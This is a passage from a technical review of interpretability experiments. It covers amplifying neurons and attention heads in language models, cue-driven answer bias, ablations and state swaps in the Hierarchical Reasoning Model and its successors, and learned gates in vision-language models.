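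Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the immature head is not a smaller version of the mature one, and that its computation has to change. They are probably right, but the amplification curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Sixteen times −0.034 is only about −0.54, far from the head's mature effect of −6.22, which would take a factor of about 183. The logit difference was also still rising at a factor of 16, and would have reached zero at around 50 if the rise had stayed linear. Normalisation makes a linear rise unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out that a much larger factor would have worked.

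The attention figures are better evidence. Multiplying a head's output doesn't change which tokens it attends to. At the low point, 99% of this head's attention went to tokens other than the second mention, so amplification mostly strengthened information from the wrong tokens. A thousand steps later, the head gave the second mention 84.9% of its attention, and its direct effect had grown about 39-fold. The transplant shows that the mature weights are enough to cause a large improvement, but it replaced both the weights that determine where the head attends and those that determine what it writes. Transplanting only the weights that determine where it attends would show how much of the improvement comes from attention.

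The finished 160M model also depends on this head. Ablating it lowers the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13 and leaves accuracy at 77.7%. In the 1B model, ablating the corresponding head removes about half of the logit difference, but accuracy remains at 99.3%.

### Gains when the model is unsure

Amplification sometimes helps. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) searched GPT-2 models for neurons (single units inside MLP blocks) that respond more to a task such as arithmetic than to neutral text, then multiplied those neurons' outputs. In GPT-2 Medium, they tried all 24 layers with seven group sizes from 3 to 25 neurons and twelve multipliers from 1.1 to 2.4, for a total of 2,016 settings on each of twelve tasks in mathematics, poetry, coding and logic.

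The results depended on how much probability the model already assigned to the right answer. The five tasks that started below 0.07 improved by 27.85% on average, and at most by 70.3%. The seven that started above 0.10 rarely improved by more than 7%. Across the twelve tasks, the rank correlation between starting probability and improvement was −0.762, with a 95% interval from −0.918 to −0.351. Akhtar and colleagues describe three zones of starting probability, although no task fell into the middle one, between 0.07 and 0.10.

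They suggest that a low probability can mean that a mechanism is present but underactive, whereas a high one means there is nothing left to amplify. Some of the pattern comes from arithmetic, though, because they measure improvement as a percentage of the starting probability. The mathematics tasks started between 0.003 and 0.026, where a gain of 27.85% adds less than one percentage point. The coding tasks started between 0.32 and 0.51, where their average gain of 3.2% adds between 1.0 and 1.6 points.

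A fairer comparison would ask how far each intervention moves the logits. If amplification adds a small amount δ to the log-odds of the right answer, which starts with probability p, then

relative improvement ≈ (1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.25, a probability of 0.01 rises by about 28% and a probability of 0.5 by about 12%, so the same push looks more than twice as effective when the model's initial confidence is low. This can't explain the whole difference, because the gains on coding were much smaller than 12%. Confidence may therefore predict the effect of amplification, but less strongly than the percentages imply.

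How the settings were chosen is a larger problem. 70.3% is the best result from a very wide search, and Akhtar and colleagues don't report choosing settings on one group of prompts and testing them on another. They also report no control using randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to the neurons they selected. Amplification can also harm performance on other tasks. In one of their tests, amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons by 2.5 lowered poetry fluency by 8 to 12 points, while amplifying poetry neurons in a much later layer had no meaningful effect on arithmetic.

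Their most striking result comes from having GPT-2 Medium label 200 sentences from reviews as positive or negative. With multipliers of around 12, accuracy rose by up to 59.1 points on the 66 sentences where the two labels were closest to a tie, but didn't change on the 45 sentences with the widest gap. The equation for m(α) predicts this difference for almost any push in a helpful direction, since near ties are the easiest to flip.

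The size of the gain is harder to explain. Accuracy on the near ties started at 34.8%, so it must have reached 93.9%, higher than the 84.4% on the sentences where the model was most confident. Akhtar and colleagues found ten neurons for positive sentiment and ten for negative, but they don't specify how they chose which group to amplify for each sentence. If they used the correct label to choose, the intervention gave the model the answer. If they amplified the same group for every sentence, much of the gain could come from an uneven mix of labels among the 66 near ties.

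### Amplifying everything so far

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, chose their settings more carefully. They wanted language models to rely more on information in the prompt. In their main test, the model reads a sentence stating a fact, then completes another sentence about it. Multiplying the whole residual stream after one layer by 5 raised Llama2-7B's accuracy from 54.3% to 75.0%. Nearly all the gain came from facts the model couldn't recall without the prompt, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 69.6%.

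They selected the layer using 500 examples separate from the test set. A second method, which needs no correct answers, gave the same layer in two of three models. They used a multiplier of 5 for this dataset and 3 for the others, but don't describe how they chose those values.

Amplifying only the attention output or only the MLP output of a layer worked much less well. The results varied erratically from layer to layer, and performance improved little at any of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that extra attention output upsets a delicate balance, and that amplifying a whole MLP strengthens all its stored knowledge equally. They didn't test either explanation.

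Their appendix points to another one. Let h be the stream after the chosen layer and a the output of the next attention block. That block reads the stream through a normalisation step, and normalising αh gives the same result as normalising h, so a doesn't change. The MLP that follows then reads

norm(αh + a) = norm(h + a/α)

and the same step applies to every block after it. Multiplying the whole stream by 5 is therefore equivalent to leaving it alone and dividing everything that later layers add by 5. Apart from a tiny constant in the normalisation formula, this is exact.

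Amplifying h thus also partially ablates the later layers. An extreme multiplier would amount to skipping those layers and reading the answer directly from h. Yuan and colleagues also tested that method, which they call "early exit". Across three Llama models, it gave 61% to 80% of the improvement from amplification. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from weakening later layers that override the prompt. Amplifying a single block's output doesn't weaken the later layers in this way, which may be why it helped so little.

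Their result is still an improvement, and it is useful if the aim is a model that follows its context. But it doesn't show that the information in h was too weak in an absolute sense. It also isn't evidence about any one component, because h contains the output of every layer up to that point.

### A strong mechanism with no free gain

A mechanism can have a large, smoothly adjustable effect on a model's answers even if no setting improves performance overall. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies cues, meaning text in a prompt that suggests an option without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". Models often abandon a correct answer when a cue points to a wrong one. When the user suggested an option but claimed to know nothing about the topic and to be almost certainly wrong, Gemma-2-2b still chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared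 with 14% without a cue.

Gupta and colleagues scaled the attention that all heads in all layers give to the cue. If the cue normally receives a share w of a head's attention, its share after scaling by λ is

λw / (λw + 1 − w)

because attention weights have to add up to 1. A cue with 30% of a head's attention would have 4% at λ = 0.1 and 63% at λ = 4. This is a gentler form of amplification than multiplying a head's output, since the share can never exceed 100%.

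In Gemma-2-2b, a λ of 0.1 removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading cues had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. The scaling depends only on where the cue is, so it applies equally to correct and misleading cues. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%. This is weak evidence of a net gain, because the test used only 40 items per condition and Gupta and colleagues give no intervals for it.

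In two pretrained models, Gupta and colleagues raised attention to misleading cues in six middle layers, in steps, from zero to four times its normal level. The cues' influence grew at every step in one model and at every step but the last in the other.

Where they intervened mattered a great deal. Some heads attend especially strongly to the letter of the suggested option, which makes them obvious candidates for amplification. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of two models from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made the models more responsive to cues. They scaled attention in one version until these heads attended to the letter as often as in the other. Scaling only the heads themselves moved the cue's influence less than halfway to the other version's level in one model and not at all in the second. Scaling six layers just below them moved it 75%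 to 99% of the way. Amplifying only the most conspicuous heads would therefore have given a misleading picture of the mechanism as a whole.

The mix of correct and misleading cues in the test set can also flatten a curve. Suppose correct cues add 30 points to a model's accuracy and misleading cues subtract 30. If half the cues are correct, the effects cancel, and average accuracy stays the same at every λ that scales both effects equally, even though the model's answers change on many questions. If 90% are correct, the cues add 24 points overall, and turning attention down until only a quarter of their effect remains would lose 18 of those points.

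## The two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. They trained the model, which has only 27 million parameters, on about 1,000 examples per task. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus on which the large language models they tested scored zero. They attributed this to its brain-inspired design, in which a slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. Other groups have since retrained the model without some of its parts and intervened on the trained version, so B and D can be compared for the same design.

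### One segment, update by update

The HRM keeps two states. Each consists of 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle grid. If x is the puzzle after conversion into numbers, z_L the fast state and z_H the slow state, the two updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces the value on the left. The modules f_L and f_H are four-layer transformers with the same design but separate weights.

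To solve a Sudoku, the fast module first updates z_L twice while z_H stays fixed. The slow module then updates z_H once, using the new z_L but not the puzzle. The model repeats this cycle once, for a total of four fast updates and two slow ones, or 24 layers of computation. An output layer then uses z_H to score every digit for every cell. It doesn't use z_L directly, so z_L can affect the answer only through z_H.

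These six updates make up one segment. A second small output, the halting signal, estimates from z_H whether the model should stop or continue. If it continues, both states carry over into another segment, up to 16 segments in total. This outer loop gives the model an effective depth of 384 layers. The halting signal mostly saves time during training, when the model uses fewer than two segments per Sudoku on average. In tests, researchers usually run all 16.

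During training, the model receives a correction after every segment, but the correction doesn't reach back into earlier segments. Even within a segment, it only passes through the last fast update and the last slow one. This shortcut saves a lot of memory, but its mathematical justification assumes that by then the states have almost reached a fixed point, where they stop changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argues that a handful of updates is too few to get that close.

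### Loops and levels on ARC puzzles

An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, measured 32% on 100 hidden tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Much larger systems score far higher, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing versions of a small model.

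ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. They didn't tune the transformer, and they kept the rest of the training and testing procedure. The transformer scored within about 5 points of the HRM. The two were level with one segment, and the HRM led with more, but its lead shrank again as the number of segments grew.

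Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the two scores as 39.0% and 35.7%, so B is 3.3 points. With 400 tasks, the standard error of this difference is about 3.4 points if the scores are independent, and somewhat smaller if the comparison is paired by task. The HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for part of its lead. The two levels may therefore help a little on these tasks, but the experiment can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

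The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained with up to 16 segments but stopped after one at test time scored over 15 points more than a model trained and tested with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives 19% for the model trained with one segment and 39% for the full model. B for the extra segments is therefore about 20 points, and D for removing them at test time is at most about 5. As with the query correction discussed earlier, the loop seems to have improved the weights during training, and most of that improvement remains when the loop is removed.

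*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor to the HRM. The TRM's accuracy was 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.50% after the fourth, and two more steps did not change it.

They also tested the task identifier, a component unrelated to hierarchy. On ARC tasks, neither model sees the example pairs during the test. Each sees only the new grid and an identifier for the task, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with each identifier. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with a blank or random ones, accuracy fell from 40% to 0%, the largest D possible. Measuring B would require a baseline model that receives the example pairs directly, and the HRM's creators told ARC Prize that such a version had done worse on a dataset as small as ARC.

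A quarter of the TRM's score comes from a step outside the network. The standard test runs the model on 1,000 rotated, recoloured or otherwise transformed copies of each task and takes a vote. A single run on the original grid gave 29.25% accuracy. A benchmark score of 40% for one of these models therefore depends on the loop, the identifiers and the voting as well as the architecture.

### Flat loops and shared networks

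Sudoku gives a clearer view of the loop because one pass is hardly ever enough. Rodrigues and Kang trained four baselines on the same 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 reshuffled copies, and tested them on 500 others. These are the results at each model's best checkpoint:

| Baseline | Parameters | Refines its answer in a loop? | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Transformer | 27M | Yes | 81.4% | 51.4% |
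| Universal Transformer | 28M | Yes | 80.7% | 48.4% |
| Plain Transformer | 27M | No | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| GRU | 25M | No | 49.6% | 0.0% |

The GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, reads the grid one cell at a time but doesn't go back to improve its answer. The two looped baselines have a single state and no levels.

Rodrigues and Kang used the publicly released HRM without retraining it. It got 81.8% of cells right on 1,000 puzzles, so B for the two levels is close to zero by this measure. They also say that the Recurrent Transformer slightly outperforms the HRM on whole puzzles, but this is less certain. The HRM's published score is 55.0%, which would put it ahead, but it solved 93 (46.5%) of the 200 puzzles they sampled for another analysis. The Recurrent Transformer's score varied from 25.4% to 51.4% between checkpoints of one training run, and the table gives the score of the checkpoint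 that did best on the test puzzles. These results are good evidence that a flat loop can do about as well as the HRM, but not that it does better.

The comparison also favors the HRM in computation. The Recurrent Transformer applies its eight layers once per step, whereas an HRM segment applies 24. Even with about three times as much computation, the two levels brought no clear gain.

The TRM removes one part of the hierarchy. It uses one small network for both kinds of update. If y is the slow state and z the fast one, the updates are

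z ← f(z + y + x), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The network can distinguish its two jobs because x is an input only for the first. Jolicoeur-Martineau treats y as the current answer and z as the working behind it, with no reference to planning or the brain. On the same Sudoku test, a TRM with 5 million parameters solved 87.4% of puzzles. A version with two separate networks solved 82.4%, so B for separating them is −5 points.

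That version also had twice as many parameters, and extra capacity seems to hurt performance with only 1,000 puzzles to learn from. Doubling the number of layers while halving the number of fast updates lowered the score to 79.5%. The 5-point drop might therefore come from the larger size rather than the separation.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, removed this difficulty by matching the number of parameters. They trained looped models with either one shared module or two separate ones on five tasks. Sharing was better for mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules had a small advantage on Sudoku and on predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. On arithmetic the two were almost identical. These results show no obvious pattern, and because separate modules help on some tasks and hurt on others, designers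 have little reason to use them by default.

Other choices in the same study mattered more. In one arithmetic test, the model had to find the missing operators in expressions with larger results than any in training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied only which updates received the correction during training, and two settings that corrected the same number of updates scored 17.9% and 71.2%. The training method also mattered for the TRM, which solved only 56.5% of Sudokus with the HRM's training shortcut, hardly more than the HRM itself.

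### Erasing, freezing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang tested whether the two levels do distinct things in the trained model, even though they contribute so little to accuracy. They used Sudoku and Maze, where the model must draw the shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid. They set a state to zero, froze it at an old value from some segment onwards, or replaced it with the same state recorded on a different "donor" puzzle. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

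| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | at most −1.0 | −38.5 | at most −4.5 |
| Freeze from step 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Donor state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state in the last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

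For Sudoku the measure is the share of correct cells, which was about 80% without any intervention. For Maze it is the share of answers with a valid path from start to goal, which was about 93%. Steps run from 0 to 15.

The donor experiment gives the clearest result for Sudoku. Replacing the slow state with a donor's in the last segment lowers cell accuracy from 78.3% to about 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about one cell in nine (11%), so the output then has little relation to the input puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang found that the model instead follows the donor's clues and even overwrites some of the digits given in the input puzzle. Making the replacement at step 4 does nearly as much damage, even though the model then has 11 more segments to recover with the correct puzzle as input. Replacing the fast state with a donor's has hardly any effect.

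Since the output layer reads only z_H, some of this contrast in the last segment comes from the architecture itself. That isn't the case at step 4, because the fast state still has plenty of time to pass its contents to the slow state. The results at step 4 are therefore better evidence that the slow state holds the developing solution.

The zeroing results are harder to interpret. Zeroing either state in every segment lowers performance by exactly 19.3 points, but this probably overstates the importance of the fast state, because freezing it doesn't lower performance at all. A frozen state can't carry new information from one segment to the next, so if that information mattered, freezing should have hurt performance too. Most of the drop from zeroing the fast state is therefore probably spoofing, caused by the zeros themselves.

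Spoofing also affects the slow state. Erasing the slow state only in the last segment causes a larger loss than erasing it in every segment, 26.0 points compared with 19.3. The slow state is blank at the same point in the last segment either way, and only the fast state differs. After a single late erasure, the fast state still contains intermediate work from a well-advanced solution, which no longer matches the blank slow state. Maze shows the same reversal, with losses of 38.5 and 32.5 points.

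Freezing the slow state is a milder test because the old value still comes from the same puzzle. When Rodrigues and Kang froze it early in the run, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Freezing it from step 4 lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and freezing it from step 8 had almost no effect. They also moved slow states between steps of the same puzzle. Putting a later state into step 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while putting the state from step 10 into one of the last three steps lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6. The directions of these changes are consistent with a solution that improves over time, but the effects are very small.

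### A different division of labour in mazes

In Maze, the donor results are reversed. A donor's fast state destroys about half of the valid paths, while a donor's slow state has almost no effect until the last segment. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path and that the slow state matters mostly for producing the final answer.

This is surprising because erasing the fast state in a single segment never lowers the score by more than 4.5 points. A likely explanation is that the model can rebuild the path from the slow state and the maze when the fast state is blank. When the fast state contains another maze's path, the model probably cannot detect the error and copies the wrong path into the slow state. The results differ greatly on this task because zeroing tests whether the model needs the fast state, while the donor experiment tests whether it uses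 the fast state's contents even when they are wrong.

The loop also finishes more of its work early in Maze than in Sudoku. The model draws a valid path in 24.7% of mazes after the first segment and in 88.7% after the second, then levels off at around 93%, so freezing either state after that can't do much harm. The labels "slow planner" and "fast worker" therefore fit Sudoku better than Maze, although the model has the same architecture in both.

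These effects barely show in token accuracy, the share of all cells labelled correctly. Erasing the slow state in every segment lowers token accuracy by only 0.8 points, or about seven of the 900 cells in a maze. The model can copy most cells from the input, so token accuracy stays high, but a single wrong cell can break a path, which is why the other measure falls by 32.5 points.

### Reading rule violations and removing them

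Rodrigues and Kang next tried to locate the model's computation more precisely than to a whole state. For Sudoku, they trained linear probes to detect whether a cell's current digit breaks the rule for its row, column or 3 × 3 box. By the last segment, the probes scored 88.3%, 87.8% and 87.5% respectively on the slow state, and almost the same on the fast state. At the first step, they scored about 74%.

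These figures should be compared with constant guessing, but Rodrigues and Kang do not report that baseline. For some of their other probes, one can estimate it from the model's own accuracy. A probe for whether a cell is correct scored 82.5% on the slow state, but about 81.8% of cells are correct, so always answering "correct" would do nearly as well. In Maze, a probe on the fast state detected whether the path was valid with 92.1% accuracy, but about 92.4% of paths are valid. The rise from 74% to 88% for rule violations might also partly reflect violations becoming rarer as the model improves its answer.

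Violation probes trained with different random seeds found similar directions in the slow state, which is further evidence that they found something real. The average cosine similarity was about 0.71, where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.035. The directions for rows, columns and boxes are even closer, at about 0.95, so the probes seem to be reading a single signal that something is wrong with a cell rather than a separate signal for each rule.

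However, removing these directions did no more damage than removing random ones. The model may still have used the information, which could have survived in other directions, as it often did after a single deletion in *Amnesic Probing*. Rodrigues and Kang don't report training fresh probes to check. The model could also recompute the violations at the next update, since it still has the whole grid. The safest conclusion is that the model doesn't depend on these particular directions.

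### Fifty top features against fifty random ones

Their last attempt to find smaller parts used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features. During a run, they encoded the model's state, set 50 features to zero, decoded the result and let the model continue. They compared removing the 50 most active features with removing 50 random ones. If the model's computation depended on a small set of important features, removing the top 50 should do more damage.

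The top features had about the same effect on performance as the random ones. On Sudoku, cell accuracy fell by about 3.6 points with the top features and 3.4 with the random ones. On Maze, valid paths fell by 3.0 and 3.35 points. On ARC-AGI-2, where the researchers used a version of the model they had trained further, the share of cells with the right colour rose by 1.3 points in both cases. No feature corresponded cleanly to a Sudoku rule either. The best match had a correlation of 0.41 with box violations, but also 0.40 with another property.

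The HRM's training shortcut, which sends corrections through only the last two updates, may have kept localised features from developing. To test this, Rodrigues and Kang trained two new HRMs from scratch on Sudoku, one with the shortcut and one in which corrections passed through the whole segment. In the first, removing the top 50 features lowered performance by 1.59 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 1.37. In the second, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. So the shortcut doesn't explain why removing top features has the same effect as removing random ones.

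Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. But the near-identical numbers could also come from the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE never reconstructs a state perfectly, so encoding and decoding it causes some damage even if no feature is set to zero. Both conditions include this damage, and they compare both with a model without an SAE. If reconstruction alone causes the 29.6-point drop in the fully corrected model, the choice of features would make no difference.

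Three details support this. Of the 2,048 features, 704 never activate and another 1,095 activate less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, only about six out of 50 would activate more often than that, so setting them to zero should have done very little. Yet it did nearly as much damage as removing the 50 strongest. The damage also doesn't grow steadily with the number of features removed, since on Sudoku it was about 12 points for 32 features but under 4 for 50. And when only 16 features were removed, the top ones did more damage than random ones, 3.1 points compared with 2.1, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

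Passing the state through the SAE without removing anything would settle this. Until someone does that, the experiment shows only that this ranking doesn't pick out a special group of 50 features. Such a group could still exist, particularly since a strongly active feature need not be influential.

### Gradual refinement or repeated guessing

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) disagree with Rodrigues and Kang's description of the HRM as refining a solution step by step. They found that although the error averaged over many Sudokus falls smoothly from one segment to the next, the error on a single puzzle typically drops a little, stays flat for many segments, and then either suddenly falls to zero or never reaches it.

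Both descriptions can fit the same data. If some puzzles have their breakthrough at step 2 and others at step 5 or 9, the average declines smoothly even though the drop on each puzzle is sudden. The freezing results above are also averages, so they show that most of the useful changes in the slow state happen before step 8, but not whether those changes are gradual.

Ren and Liu attribute the plateaus to false fixed points, which are states that the model keeps returning to even though the corresponding answer is wrong. On one puzzle, they started the model from many states and found that it moved towards whichever fixed point was closer, the true one or the false one. The false one had fewer rule violations than the states around it, so the model would have had to pass through states with more violations to reach the right answer. Some failed runs settle at a false fixed point, while others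 never settle. Rodrigues and Kang likewise found that the model converges when it solves a puzzle, with the size of each update shrinking from about 3.0 to 0.09, but keeps oscillating when it fails.

More attempts should help if a wrong answer is partly bad luck. Ren and Liu made nine extra versions of each puzzle by relabelling the digits (turning every 1 into a 7, for example), ran the model on all of them and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting across ten checkpoints from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with extra, easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

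Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to the training data because they found that the HRM can fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell. On puzzles with a single missing row or cell, it reached and kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. They treat this as further evidence that the model guesses, but it may have more to do with the original training data, which contained only extremely hard puzzles. Training on partly solved copies of those puzzles eliminated these failures, but accuracy on the hard test set rose only to 59.9%.

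"Guessing" is a reasonable name for settling on the first stable answer without checking it, but it understates what the HRM does. The model solves about half of these puzzles in one run, while a blind guess would hardly ever fill in 50 or more empty cells correctly. A better description might be a search that makes good progress but gets stuck, which would also benefit from restarts.

Ren and Liu explain the model's successes, failures and plateaus without distinguishing between its two levels. They treat a whole segment as a single function of a single combined state. They expect most other looped models to behave similarly.

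### Does the hierarchy help interpretation more than accuracy?

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the hierarchy isn't what makes the HRM accurate, and that it is valuable because it lets researchers intervene on two states separately. The claim about accuracy seems right for the HRM but is doubtful for looped models in general.

"Hierarchy" can mean that a model has two networks or that it has two states. The evidence is fairly consistent that separate networks don't help, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a second state improves performance. A TRM with one state and the same number of updates solved 71.9% of Sudokus, compared with 87.4% for the TRM with two, so B for the second state is 15.5 points. A version with seven states solved 77.6%, which is also lower than the version with two.

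*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports an even larger loss. Its single-state model, in which each update replaced the old state, solved 99.3% of training puzzles by the end of training, but its two runs scored 57.4% and 52.5% on new puzzles. The TRM averaged 77.3% at the end of training and 88.3% at its best checkpoint. The single-state model had largely memorised the training set, which contained only 1,000 distinct puzzles.

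This seems to contradict the results of Rodrigues and Kang, whose single-state Recurrent Transformer kept up with the HRM. Putting the Sudoku scores together suggests why it doesn't:

| Design | Trained with the HRM's method | Trained with longer corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, two networks | 55.0% | 82.4% |
| Two states, one network | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| One state | 51.4% | 71.9%, or 52.5–57.4% in the later runs |

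The table mixes laboratories, model sizes and other details, so small differences mean little. But in the first column all three designs are within about 5 points of each other, while in the second the single state is far behind. With the HRM's training method, something other than the architecture may have limited every version. Once better training removed that limit, the second state became valuable. B therefore depends on both the component and how it is trained, and a B near zero can mean that something else was limiting performance in the experiment.

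Glass and colleagues went on to show that the second state isn't strictly necessary either. They kept one state but let its channels (the 512 numbers for each cell) change at different speeds:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·f(norm(s) + x)

The rate a is 1 for the fastest channel, so each new output replaces its content. The slowest channel has a rate of 1/49 and still holds about 54% of its old content after 30 updates. The output layer reads only the slower half of the channels. This model averaged 91.2% on new puzzles. It scored 81.9% when every channel had the same rate of 1/7, and 86.9% when the output layer read all the channels.

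Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed that the model needs the second state to keep its answer separate from its working. Glass and colleagues propose instead that a slow route to the output makes memorisation harder, because a shortcut learned in the fast channels can't reach the answer directly. Their results favour this second explanation, although their design also lets the model keep its answer and working in different channels. If they are right, the benefit should shrink with more training puzzles, but their ablations all used the same 1,000 puzzles and so don't test this.

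Giving the HRM slow and fast parts may thus have been a good idea that its training method couldn't make use of, while the separate networks added little. Saying that hierarchy doesn't improve accuracy would hide this difference.

The claim about interpretation has less evidence behind it. Because the HRM has two states, Rodrigues and Kang could swap one and leave the other alone, which revealed a clear division of labour that was not visible in the accuracy figures. But they ran these interventions only on the HRM. To show that the hierarchy makes a model easier to interpret, they would have to run the same interventions on the flat Recurrent Transformer and learn less from them. That model also produces a readable answer at every step, and researchers can freeze or replace its state.

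Having two states also helps researchers interpret the model only at the level of whole states. The probes and the SAE found no small set of directions within the states that explained the model's behaviour. The states' roles also differ between Sudoku and Maze, so a researcher can't infer what a state contains from the fact that it is "slow". Researchers could directly test whether the separate states are needed by swapping only the fast or only the slow channels of Glass and colleagues' model between puzzles. If those swaps separated the answer from the working as cleanly as swaps do in the HRM's Sudoku runs, researchers could have the same access without a second module or a second state.

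## Gated relational signals in vision-language models

The HRM has to use its two states, because everything it computes about a puzzle passes through them. Engineers also add optional components to models that already work, such as extra information scaled by a learned gate. In theory, training will open the gate if the information helps and close it if it doesn't. *The Gate Always Closes* (Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and reports that the gate ended at or near zero in every design. But the gate's value was a poor guide to how the models used the information, since a gate of 0.005 changed one model's accuracy far more than gates of about 0.4 changed the accuracy of others.

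### A graph of nested and separate regions

Farazi and colleagues mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which an image encoder turns a picture into 576 tokens and a language model processes them together with the text. They froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights amounting to about 0.1% of the model.

The added component starts from 36 rectangular regions of the picture. For every pair of regions, it computes a relation from their visual features, relative positions and relative sizes, then combines these relations into one embedding per region. Two extra losses shape the embeddings. If more than 80% of region a lies inside region b, the first loss is

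max(0, φ(a, b) − η·ω(b))

where φ is the angle between the two embeddings, ω(b) is the half-width of a cone around b, and η is a learned factor that sets how strict the test is. The loss is zero once a falls inside the widened cone, so a saddle should end up in the cone of the horse that wears it. If the regions barely overlap, the second loss, max(0, π/2 − φ(a, b)), pushes their embeddings towards a right angle. The embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Large scenes can sit near the centre with wide cones, and small objects further out with narrow ones.

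The graph can reach the language model in two ways. One adds a bias to the attention between image tokens:

bias = tanh(score × softplus(β)), where softplus(β) = ln(1 + e^β)

The other turns the four most relevant relations into prefix tokens, places them after the image tokens and multiplies them by tanh(γ). The learned gate parameters β and γ both start at zero, so the bias starts at a strength of 0.69 and the prefix starts shut off.

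### Gates that closed and gates that never opened

| Design on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gate strength at the start | Gate strength at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attention bias, stronger geometric losses | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Attention bias, weaker geometric losses | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Attention bias, trained to tell right captions from wrong ones | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| Prefix rescaled to the size of text tokens | 0 | −0.36 |
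| Raw prefix | 0 | +0.005 |

The word "closes" fits only the third design well. The first two gates lost about 40% of their strength. The fourth moved away from zero to −0.36, so it passes the signal at about a third of full strength with its sign reversed. The raw prefix's gate hardly changed.

Farazi and colleagues also trained the raw-prefix design on Qwen2-VL-7B in 15 runs and on InternVL3-8B in three. No gate ended above 0.018 on Qwen2-VL-7B or more than 0.006 from zero on InternVL3-8B. These gates also started at zero, and training lasted only 4,000 steps, compared with about 177,000 for most LLaVA runs. The replications therefore mostly show that the gates didn't open.

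A gate can stay near its starting value for reasons unrelated to how useful the signal is. *Scalable and Accurate Self-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning* (2023) found that the gates on a language model's visual input moved by less than 0.05 during fine-tuning. Starting those gates at about 0.8 instead of 0 narrowed the video-captioning gap between a network without pretraining and a pretrained one from 20.8 points to 5.3.

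Fang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Adaptation Fails*, studied gates on learned prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In two of their designs, the average gate ended at 0.498 and 0.499, almost the same as the 0.5 that the gate function gives for a parameter of zero. In their main design, the gates' gradients, which determine how training adjusts them, were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the prompts' gradients. Part of that gap is expected because there are far fewer gates than prompt values, but raising the gates' learning rate 50-fold didn't help. On satellite images, a gated model scored 76.1, compared with 68.3 for the original design. A version with equivalent extra parameters and no gates scored 80.6, so the gating itself probably didn't cause the gain.

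Starting a gate at zero also at first prevents the task from training the content that the gate controls. If a model adds g·t to its activations, the task gradient for the content t is proportional to g, so it is zero when g = 0. The gate therefore has to start opening before the task has trained t.

### Two proposed causes

Farazi and colleagues suggest that the gate may get no useful gradient, or that the signal may make the loss worse. The first idea comes from a lemma about distinguishing a correct caption from a wrong one for the same image. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores that the model gives the two captions, and v(I) the vector that the component adds for image I. To a first approximation, the activations are

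h = h₀ + γ·v(I)

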